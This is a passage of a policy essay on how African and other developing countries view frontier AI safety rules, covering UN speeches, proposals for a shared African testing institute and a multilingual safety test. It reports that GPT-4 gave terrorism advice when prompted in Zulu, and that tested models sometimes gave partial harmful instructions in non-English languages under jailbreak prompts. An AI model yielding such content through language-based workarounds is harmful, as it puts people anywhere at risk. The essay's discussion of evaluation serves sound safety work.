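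The Council first met in person in March 2026, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026) reports progress on policy, training and partnerships but names no specific result. On 1 December Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL) launched a network of experts to help the Council's six working groups. The groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). None is devoted to safety, although the governance group could take it up.

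### African speeches at the UN in September 2026

By September 2026 AI had become a standard subject at the UN. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised it that year, up from five in 2022.

DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, gave the clearest African statement of the claim that developing countries should help write AI norms. She was speaking at a Security Council session that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also addressed. She said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", as Dunya News reports, and should not simply receive norms that they had not adequately participated in creating.

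DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the General Assembly that her country is the world's leading cobalt producer and a major power in copper, according to allAfrica's *81e Assemblée générale de l'ONU, New York* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that she linked these minerals to AI infrastructure and backed both the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for capacity building. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made a similar connection, saying that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" and calling for the continent to process more of its own minerals instead of exporting them raw.

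Nigeria took a different position. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but stressed what it could do for health, farming, schools and government.

These positions conflict in ways that would affect a minimum standard. Suppose the drafters proposed that every frontier developer test its models for help with cyberattacks before release. The objection from DR Congo's Kayikwamba Wagner would lose much of its force if developing countries had helped to write the test. Nigeria might object even if many Africans had helped to write it, if it thought the test would delay useful products for the sake of a remote danger. It would want evidence that the rule did not reduce its access to those products.

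The case for African countries having a say in AI standards rests on two grounds. Kayikwamba Wagner argues that those who have to live with norms should help write them, which would give every state a claim. The other argument is based on minerals, so a country with no cobalt or copper would have a weaker claim. It is better suited to bargaining over factories, investment and a share of revenue than over the content of a safety test. Even there its force is uncertain, because most cobalt goes into batteries and a government that withheld its exports would immediately lose income.

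One sentence in a speech is weak evidence of Nigeria's policy. Nigeria signed both the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models, and the Kigali declaration, and its minister sits on the Africa AI Council. The word "paranoia" may have referred more to the wave of alarm about AI that autumn than to any particular rule.

### The case for a shared safety institute

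Africa's 54 countries are unlikely to each get their own AI safety institute like those several rich countries have set up to test advanced models. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, point out that recommended timelines for building national AI governance run from 12 months to more than 24, because many countries lack the people and institutions to move faster. Trained evaluators are scarce, and the AU's strategy describes how hard it is to keep them. If every government tried to hire its own team, most would probably fail to find any testers.

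The AU's planned centre of excellence on safety and security would be one way to share the work. The AU's strategy schedules 2025 and 2026 as the years to designate such centres, so the deadline is the end of this month. Wiaterek and her co-authors, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would instead put the work under the Africa AI Council. The Council would first convene a temporary group of experts to agree a common African position and represent the continent abroad. It would then set up a permanent task force to check whether models used in Africa meet African safety standards. National teams could form later and exchange methods through the task force.

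Much of the task force's value would come from testing models in African languages, which nobody else has much reason to do. Language models perform worse and make more false claims in African languages than in English. Their safeguards are also easier to get around in languages with little training data. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may do better, but testing only in English would not show whether they do.

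The Zulu case also doesn't fit the usual division between model risk, which comes from what a model can do, and deployment risk, which depends on where people use it. A safeguard that fails in Zulu endangers everyone, not only Zulu speakers, because an attacker anywhere can translate a request into Zulu. The drafters of a minimum standard therefore have a selfish reason to want African testers. Testers could also test for more local risks, such as the use of AI avatars to spread disinformation, which has already happened in Burkina Faso, and threats to elections and national infrastructure.

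The obstacles are considerable. Governments would have to agree on a host, and the AU's centre and a Council task force could end up competing for the same few experts and donors. Wiaterek and colleagues also ask how independent the body should be and how close to policymakers, since closeness could reduce its independence. They expected the Council to avoid positions that favour heavy regulation, because its purpose is to promote the industry. That purpose also means the Council is not a natural host for a body that tests AI for safety, and its choice of working groups since then is not encouraging.

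Access to the models is a further problem that money alone would not solve. Unlike the European Commission, an African task force could not demand access, so it would have to ask developers or test the versions already on sale. Testing released versions would be enough to find a safeguard that fails in Hausa or Amharic, but too late to stop a dangerous model from being released. A minimum standard could require developers to give recognised regional testers access before release. African governments would then gain something concrete from rules that otherwise offer them little.

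### Whether Africa is uninterested in frontier safety

Frontier dangers have only a small place in the AU's strategy, the Kigali declaration and the Council's working groups, which is fair evidence that African governments have other priorities. Wiaterek and colleagues, who want this to change, acknowledge that safety and security remain "background issues" for many African countries and that leaders have given bias more attention than other risks. Some African researchers also stress how the continent differs from others. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input* describes the opportunities and challenges that AI brings for Africans as "different from those elsewhere".

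Frontier risks are a low priority for the AU, but it has shown some interest in them by putting existential risk on its diplomatic agenda and proposing an ethics board for large systems. Representatives of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda advised on the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which covers biological attacks and loss of control as well as bias and jobs. African research groups that a regional task force could build on include the ILINA Program, Action Lab Africa and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. The Brookings proposal warns that advanced AI could cause devastation on a huge scale, even human extinction, before its promised benefits arrive, and that Africa could suffer disproportionately. The research groups are small and their views are not government policy, but they show that concern about frontier models extends beyond the countries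 that build them.

Kenya is the strongest counterexample among governments. It was the only African country among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 to work together on testing. Wiaterek and her co-authors therefore slightly overstate the case when they write of Africa's "exclusion" from the network's discussions. Kenya has no mandate to speak for the other 53 African states, and the AU has no seat in the network. A member also needs its own evaluators to influence how the network tests models. A shared institute could supply them to Kenya and to countries that have never taken part in the discussions.

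## Where other developing countries agree and where they differ

Nigeria and DR Congo want different things from frontier AI rules, and opinions vary even more across the developing world. The joint texts on AI that developing countries often sign make them look more united than their leaders sounded in New York in September 2026.

### The texts they have signed together

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity building, without a vote on 1 July 2024. China proposed it and more than 140 states co-sponsored it. It encourages countries that have the technology to help others with skills, infrastructure and research. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. The United States supported the resolution, although that clause sounds like a complaint about American export controls on chips. Its support committed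 it to little, because General Assembly resolutions have no binding force, as Cai and Guan (2026) note in *The Differentiated Global South*.

The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They put the UN at the centre of global AI governance and also upheld each state's right to regulate AI under its own laws. These positions are easy to combine as long as the UN makes no binding rules. Russia has since leaned towards national regulation. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that states should decide at national level how to keep humans in control of AI, according to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Even a government that wanted a UN treaty could have signed the Rio statement, so it is weak evidence of what any BRICS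 member would accept from a frontier standard.

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Its main theme is spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments are voluntary. Both the United States and China endorsed it, so it is poor evidence that developing countries hold a separate position. Like the other two texts, it places no duties on companies that train frontier models.

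### Priorities at the Global Dialogue

The consultations before the Global Dialogue of July 2026 show what different groups put first. They ran for six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That result does not separate rich governments from poor ones, but developing countries make up most of the UN's membership and probably account for much of the support for capacity building. A government that ranks safety second may still care about it a good deal.

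In Geneva, the co-chair from El Salvador spoke of member states "eager to finally have a say", according to the UN transcript *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE reports that in their summary the co-chairs went beyond access to AI and stressed the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, especially in developing countries.

The difference matters for a frontier standard because a developer can provide access by selling its model cheaply in Dhaka, but it cannot so easily provide a regulator there who knows how to test the model. Song Haitao, a member of the Scientific Panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said at the Dialogue that countries of the Global South generally lacked the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, another Chinese report (王 and 陈, 2026). Song then praised China's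 training programmes for developing countries, so he was partly promoting a remedy, but Wiaterek and her co-authors describe the same shortage in Africa.

### Six positions in New York

In the General Assembly's debate that September, 128 delegations raised AI, about two-thirds of those that spoke, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

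The heads of two frontier developers asked the Council for something close to a minimum standard. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and assessing their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier models. The American government was much less receptive, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The developing countries that spoke that week were therefore responding to several Western positions.

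Their own positions varied at least as much. The table sorts six governments by their statements, mostly as quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. The last column is an inference because none of the six described in detail what a standard for frontier developers should contain.

| Government | What it asked for | What it would probably want from a frontier standard |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Binding law |
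| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape | A part in the drafting |
| Pakistan | Pacing of frontier AI without gatekeeping | Limits on the leading developers that do not hold others back |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Practical help alongside the safety duties |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models | Room for Indian models and Indian rules |
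| Argentina | No pre-emptive regulation | As little as possible, or no standard |

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the UN General Assembly that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. Türkiye is not a typical developing country, because it belongs to the OECD and the G20 but not to the Group of 77. A convention would bind only the states that ratified it, and President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A convention in the near future would therefore probably not cover most frontier developers. Secretary-General Guterres asked for something less demanding, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight.

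Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". This is almost purely a demand for input legitimacy. It stops short of a veto and leaves open how strict the rules should be. It would still be hard to meet, because a standard is most likely to come from places where Barbados has no seat. Some larger developing countries have a little more access. Tanner and colleagues note that France brought India, Brazil, Kenya and Egypt into the discussions at the G7 summit in June 2026.

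Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, and supported guardrails and regulation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). But he warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back. Pakistan wants these decisions made in UN forums open to every state, and it is also a founding member of China's new AI organisation.

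Pakistan's emphasis changed within a year. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, used a Council debate to demand that the UN Charter and international law fully govern military AI, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025). In 2026 Dar still spoke of an arms race, but he also raised civilian frontier models. Some other governments without frontier developers may also be forming their views as the subject comes up, which would give the drafters of a standard more room to persuade them.

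Bangladesh has taken a steadier position under two different governments. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman said he did not want "today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide", almost the same phrase that DR Congo's prime minister had used a day earlier. A year before, under the previous government, a Bangladeshi envoy had told the Council that AI's benefits should be "inclusive of all" and its threats should not harm the most vulnerable, the Dhaka Tribune reported.

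Rahman's request for technology transfer could conflict with a frontier standard, depending on which technology is transferred. Under most of the texts that a standard would draw on, developers are expected to protect their models' weights from theft, and each additional copy gives thieves another target. Training people, providing cheaper online access to a model or helping with smaller open models would raise far fewer security problems.

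India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and its own way of deploying them. That right is compatible with a minimum standard under which an Indian company could train a frontier model with the same duties as an American one, but not with a system in which today's AI leaders decide who may train one. Jaishankar also said AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, which suggests India expects to supply the technology to poorer countries as well as use it.

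Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control of AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered tax incentives, as well as limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Argentina's objection to a frontier standard has little to do with who wrote it. A minimum standard should also reduce incentives like the ones Milei offered. If a frontier developer moved to Argentina, the country's refusal to join would leave a serious gap in the standard's coverage.

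Of the six governments, the three in the G20 (Argentina, India and Türkiye) differ mainly over how far regulation should go. The other three each ask, in some form, for the powerful states to include them. With only six cases, this pattern may be chance. Jahangir and Hendrix chose statements that show a range, which probably makes developing countries look more divided than a reading of all 128 would. Speeches to the General Assembly are also aimed partly at voters at home.

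### A typology from Shanghai

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In July 2026 they published a typology that classifies governments by what they can do about AI and what they want from governing it. They measure capability in five areas (infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and regulation) and place it in one of three tiers. There is no "high" tier, because they think virtually no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in every area. They judge a government's priorities from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships, and then cross-check the result. A state may show features of more than one type.

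| Type | Capability | Usual approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Treats AI governance as part of development policy | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Keeps its options open through non-binding regional guidelines | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Builds its own computing capacity and promotes its own rules | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
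| External-embedding | Weak | Adopts templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific island states, Caribbean nations |

Cai and Guan's evidence is mostly about unequal resources. American companies received 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025 ($285.9 billion of $344.7 billion). Inequality within the Global South is also large. More than 95% of people are online in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, compared with about 41% in Nigeria and 32% in Rwanda. Stronger countries may therefore care most about their industries and their influence over standards, and weaker ones about infrastructure and finance.

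For this reason Cai and Guan predict that the Global South is unlikely to become an organised "third pole" in AI governance in the near term. They expect looser coalitions on affordable computing, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services, none of which is a safety duty for frontier developers. If they are right, developing countries will cooperate most readily on what they want alongside a standard, and the drafters will have to negotiate the standard itself with several groups.

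The number of data centres in a country is a crude measure of its computing power, because it doesn't reflect how much each centre holds. Cai and Guan count about 369 data centres in China, fewer than the roughly 500 each in Germany and Britain. But according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the Scientific Panel's July report, China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, second only to the United States with about 75%.

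The categories also fit the September speeches unevenly. India's position was largely the one expected from its category. Barbados, as a Caribbean state, falls among those that take their rules from others, but Mottley asked to help write them. Cai and Guan partly anticipate this by insisting that such states lack the means to write rules, not the will. Argentina's hostility to regulation and Türkiye's wish for a convention have no obvious place in the categories, which do not separate governments by whether they want binding international rules. The categories are more useful for explaining why developing countries disagree than for predicting which side each will take on a frontier standard.

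The place of publication also matters, because Cai and Guan wrote for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Chinese ministries and the city government organise. They treat China as one of three outside powers that influence the Global South, although China often negotiates alongside the Group of 77. They also argue that inclusion depends more on "capability provision" than on representation in negotiations, which suits a country offering cheap infrastructure and open models. DR Congo and Barbados would hardly agree that representation matters less. The prediction of disunity is more credible, because it does little to help a Chinese government that likes to present itself as a champion of the Global South. Cai and Guan also acknowledge worries about becoming dependent on Chinese technology.

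They observe that developing countries have the most influence in bodies such as the General Assembly, whose decisions are not binding, and the least in the technical standards bodies and export control arrangements that have more practical effect. This bears directly on the authorship claim, because a government could speak at every Global Dialogue and still have no engineer in the working group that decides how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

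### What civil-society coalitions want

Governments are not the only ones who speak for the Global South. Three days before the Geneva meeting, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, declared that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists their five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South for an industry it does not control
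- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate law under which every state must act but richer ones must do more
- action against corporate impunity in data and AI supply chains
- data rules that deliver equity between countries
- investment in public computing power that serves the whole world

Several of these demands overlap with what governments want, particularly the one for computing power. The coalitions and governments differ most clearly over companies. The coalitions blame a handful of American and Chinese corporations, which they say control more than 90% of AI data centre capacity, while many governments would like those companies to invest. In the same month, the leaders of Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft on a new AI for Good Global Commission, according to Tanner and colleagues. A government that wants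 a company's investment can still regulate it, but has a reason to be lenient.

South Africa and the coalitions have a related difference over minerals. Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, asked for more processing of raw materials in Africa, which amounts to asking for a better place in the supply chain. The coalitions object to how people and land are treated where the minerals are mined, and processing them in Africa would not necessarily change that.

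The coalitions want AI development based on human rights, which puts them closer to Uruguay's statement in Geneva than to that of the Group of 77, of which Uruguay is a member. A standard that refers to human rights would therefore divide Southern governments from each other as well as from Northern ones.

The coalitions and their allies also want a place in the negotiations. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network with members in over 60 countries, told governments in Geneva that digital cooperation had succeeded when they worked with civil society, engineers, academics and companies (APC, 2026). Russia's representative told the Security Council that dialogue on AI should be between governments. Under that approach, a developing country could join the drafting while its domestic critics were left out. Those critics have their own legitimacy problem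 because nobody elected them, but they may raise harms that a government would rather not discuss.

The coalitions' five headline demands do not include testing models for catastrophic risks. The demand about corporate impunity is the closest, and these groups might support a frontier standard that made developers answerable for harm in poorer countries. The principle of differentiated responsibilities would be harder to apply to such a standard. A standard limited to frontier developers already spares most poor countries. If self-declared developing countries could also give their own companies lighter duties, China might claim the exemption for some of the world's most capable models. The principle would make more sense for deciding who pays for testing centres and computing power than for deciding how carefully a developer must test.

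### What nearly all of them want, and what divides them

Almost all developing countries want a say in the rules, help building capacity and affordable access to AI. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the Geneva meeting that AI was too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Governments mean different things by these demands. India wants a say partly as a future supplier, while Bangladesh wants access mainly as a user. But the demands do not contradict each other, and drafters could meet them without first settling how strict a frontier standard should be.

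The same governments disagree about binding rules. Türkiye wants them and Argentina does not, while India's stress on national freedom suggests that it would accept them only on narrow subjects. The rivalry between the United States and China adds to the division. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative behind the statement, less than two weeks before El Salvador co-chaired the UN's Dialogue. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's organisation. El Salvador's example suggests that a country can work with both powers and the UN at once. A country that does so may avoid a binding text that either power opposes.

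Slowing development is more divisive still. Among the developing countries whose statements Jahangir and Hendrix collected, only Pakistan gave the idea qualified support. Nigeria's remark about "paranoia" and Milei's speech suggest opposition, and countries still waiting for the gains in health and farming would have to wait longer. A minimum standard need not slow development much, since a developer can test its models and report incidents while it trains the next one. If the drafters added a limit on the pace of frontier development, they would need to convince Pakistan that the limit would not also keep it behind, and they would probably lose any chance of Argentina's support.

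## Which dangers frontier rules test for, and which they leave out

Developing countries disagree about how strict frontier rules should be, but many of their governments and researchers complain that the tests required of developers address the dangers that worry the states drafting the rules. This complaint is partly right. The dangers that developers must assess differ a good deal from the harms that writers in developing countries describe first, though many of those harms come from systems that no frontier developer built.

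### Two lists of dangers

The EU code requires every developer it covers to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Most company frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control, but fewer cover manipulation. A developer typically sets a threshold of dangerous capability, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if it has. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) points out that the companies define these thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification.

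Writers in developing countries tend to start with different problems. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) lists credit-scoring systems that shut informal workers out of loans, digital identity schemes that citizens cannot refuse, automated welfare decisions with no appeal, and medical translation that fails in languages nobody tested. She works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research group, and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. In a joint statement before the Geneva meeting, civil-society coalitions added the treatment of workers and land in AI's supply chain.

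*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers and practitioners from Africa, gives more space to politics. It reports that activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear facial recognition cameras will help the authorities track opponents, and that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war in Ethiopia. Priorities also differ between regions. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias that draws on 20 interviews with people who test and audit AI, names fraud by criminal groups in Southeast Asia, environmental damage and control over indigenous data in the Pacific, and human rights in Latin America.

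The two lists overlap on manipulation. Segun and colleagues describe how a self-described youth organisation in Ghana used ChatGPT to write comments during a presidential election, until OpenAI found and banned the accounts. A duty on developers to watch for misuse can therefore reduce a harm that African researchers take seriously. Segun and colleagues also sort their risks under the three headings of the *International AI Safety Report* (malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole), so they are asking for a fuller account of AI safety rather than rejecting the existing one.

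Surveillance is a more awkward case, because the buyer of the technology is often a government that would be negotiating the standard. A state that films its critics has little reason to ask for a rule against doing so. Drafters who consulted only governments would probably hear less about facial recognition than researchers and activists would tell them.

### Model risk and deployment risk

According to Orembo, one list covers model risk, such as a model's ability to deceive its testers or help with a biological attack, and the other covers deployment risk, which depends on how, and on whom, an institution uses a system.

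Suppose two lenders use the same model to score loan applicants. In one country, most applicants have payslips, and anyone rejected can complain to a regulator. In the other, most people work informally and have few records, so the model rejects many who would have repaid, and nobody reviews its decisions. A laboratory test of the model would give the same result for both lenders, so it would miss this difference. The Scientific Panel similarly holds that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings.

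Orembo's second argument is that a transparency report or a public safety framework does little by itself. It works when a data protection authority investigates what it reveals, a court orders a remedy or a newspaper embarrasses the company. In her view, safety proposals often assume that such institutions exist, along with reliable electricity and formal labour markets that generate records, but disclosure may change nothing where they are missing.

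This argument is stronger for deployment risk than for model risk. If a developer in California discloses that its model can help someone make a pathogen, and officials there press it to fix the problem, people in Malawi benefit without a Malawian court having to act, as long as the developer makes the fix everywhere. But if the developer discloses that the model makes medical errors in Chichewa, the warning protects patients only if somebody in Malawi reads it and can stop a clinic from using the model.

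Frontier developers also deploy their own models, which makes the distinction less clear. India and Brazil account for the second and third largest shares of visits to ChatGPT, after the United States, according to Dias. When someone in São Paulo asks ChatGPT about a rash, no local company stands between the developer and the user, and the developer controls much of the deployment.

The second is that a model can have a flaw that matters only in some societies. Dias gives the example of caste. A common test of bias in language models covers age, disability, gender, race, religion and several other characteristics, but not caste, so a model that discriminates by caste could pass it. Evaluators who adapted the test for India had to rewrite questions, have people check that they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures. This example supports the content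 claim better than any harm that arises only after a sale, because the danger is in the model and the test misses it.

### One mistranslation, from the test to the patient

The best-known example of a language failure is a tool that translated antibiotics as insecticide. The Scientific Panel and Orembo both cite this example, which comes from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 1,000 Google Translate translations from English, half into Amharic and half into Tigrinya, two languages of Ethiopia. Half the sentences gave general health information and half came from a Boston hospital's discharge notes for patients. Native speakers graded the translations, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the grades.

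In Tigrinya, the tool consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide". One note was meant to tell a patient that antibiotics through a drip had improved an infection and that the patient would go home with antibiotics to take by mouth. The tool wrote "insecticide" both times. In other sentences it dropped the name of a medicine, or the "non" from "non-weight bearing", which reversed the doctor's instruction.

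The insecticide sentence could reach a patient as follows:

1. The developer tests its model for help with weapons and cyberattacks. None of these tests involves a hospital note in Tigrinya.
2. A clinic without an interpreter pastes the note into a free translation tool.
3. The doctor does not read Tigrinya and cannot see the mistake. Translating the text back into English might reveal it, but only if someone has the time.
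4. The patient reads an instruction to swallow insecticide, sensibly leaves the tablets alone, and the infection returns.
5. The clinic records a relapse. Nobody reports a software error, so the developer never learns of it.

Only the translation step in this sequence is documented. Nigatu and her co-authors worked with test sentences, and no patient was harmed. They chose sentences full of medical terms and deliberately included many that translated badly, so their error rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

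The case is weak evidence about frontier models because it involved Google Translate, a translation service that a minimum standard for frontier developers would probably not have covered. A current frontier model might translate the note correctly. But the problem is not confined to older tools. Nigatu and colleagues cite earlier research in which both ChatGPT and Google Translate did much worse on hospital discharge instructions in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese.

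They also tried rewording the English before translating it, and translating by way of a related language. Neither reduced the danger to patients when the translation system was poor. A careful clinic can refuse to use such a tool but cannot make it safe, so the developer has to bear some of the responsibility.

### What the Scientific Panel found

The Scientific Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 gives the claim about unequal risk more official backing. It finds the Global South disproportionately exposed to AI's security risks because these countries depend on foreign software and are less able to withstand and repair damage, and because gaps in data make systems perform worse there. It also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. A scam in East Africa, for example,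 might use mobile money and a local language.

The supporting evidence is uneven. On unsafe answers, the Panel cites a 2024 study of multilingual safety and work by Nigatu and colleagues, but neither covers the latest models. One passage claims that poorer countries are more vulnerable to misuse but cites only a data set of stereotypes in several languages, which does not measure how well a country withstands an attack. The Panel also estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. This harm is serious and large in scale, but without a comparable figure for rich countries, the estimate cannot show that the risk is greater in poor ones.

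Orembo also credits the Panel with warning that AI systems are least predictable in low-resource environments, but the Panel's report makes only the narrower claim that missing data reduces performance in local contexts. A system can perform badly and still be predictable, as when the Tigrinya translations made the same mistake every time. Predictability matters because regulators can warn clinics about a known error but not about one that comes and goes.

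The Panel acknowledges that most research on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-speaking settings, so the evidence is thinnest where the Panel thinks exposure is greatest. Costa Rica's science minister said at the Geneva dialogue that concentrated AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks, according to Orembo. "Disproportionately exposed" is more a plausible expert judgement than a measured result. The Panel had only three months to write the report, and its members did not have to endorse every point. Its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

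The same report describes successes, which also depend on local conditions. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved many from blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat those it identified. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to a clinical assistant that translates to and from Kinyarwanda. A rule that kept AI out of poorly resourced clinics would have prevented these gains.

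### A joint test in ten languages

The best evidence on whether safeguards hold outside English comes from the international network of government AI institutes. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two openly downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

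The testers began with 699 English prompts, of which 251 were attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking). The others concerned privacy (148), violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property (100 each). People and machines translated the prompts, though only in part for some languages, and native speakers checked the results. A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. Human reviewers also judged the answers and overruled the model when they disagreed with it.

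Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, including Mandarin and Japanese as well as Kiswahili. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. On the full set of prompts, a gap of ten percentage points would mean about 70 more unacceptable answers. The reviewers accepted more than 80% of one model's answers and more than 60% of the other's, so the choice of model may matter as much as the choice of language. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest in protecting intellectual property.

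Some failures would not show up in a count of refusals. In Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. They also produced more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Answers had to be relevant as well as safe, so part of the gap with English may reflect poor command of a language rather than a failed safeguard.

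The result is less alarming than the case in which GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism in Zulu, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Vij and colleagues counted only one run per language and had few reviewers. Both models date from 2024, and neither was at the frontier. Kiswahili, the only African language tested, has far more speakers and written material than most others on the continent. Many prompts still had foreign content after translation, such as English names or references to Japanese media figures.

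The test measured only whether ordinary safeguards still work in other languages. It left out most of the dangers on either list. It had no category for biological weapons, loss of control, medical advice, credit or welfare.

### Who belongs to the network

The network had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor India was a founder. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names every founder except the United States as a participant in the joint test. The members have since renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

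Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described his country in February 2026 as the only member from the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). His description is fair if "Global South" means countries that lack money and testers. Singapore is also a member and could be counted as part of the Global South because it belongs to the Group of 77, but it is one of the richest countries in the world, and its institute led the joint test.

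Membership in the network affects what gets tested. The organisers chose languages in which the institutes had fluent speakers, so Kenya's membership probably helped get Kiswahili included. The test also included Telugu and Farsi, although neither India nor Iran was a founding member. A country outside the network can therefore have its language tested if someone inside speaks it, but it cannot count on that, and it has no say in which harms the prompts cover.

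### Why frontier dangers also threaten developing countries

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that the risks from weapons and cyberattacks are likely to fall hardest on states with fewer resources to absorb a shock. The content claim can suggest instead that these are rich countries' problems. In 2022 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up computer systems and demand payment, hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica. The country declared a national emergency, and the attack cost its economy about 2.4% of annual GDP. The attackers did not use a frontier model, so the case is evidence of how badly a smaller state can suffer, but not of how much AI would add to the harm.

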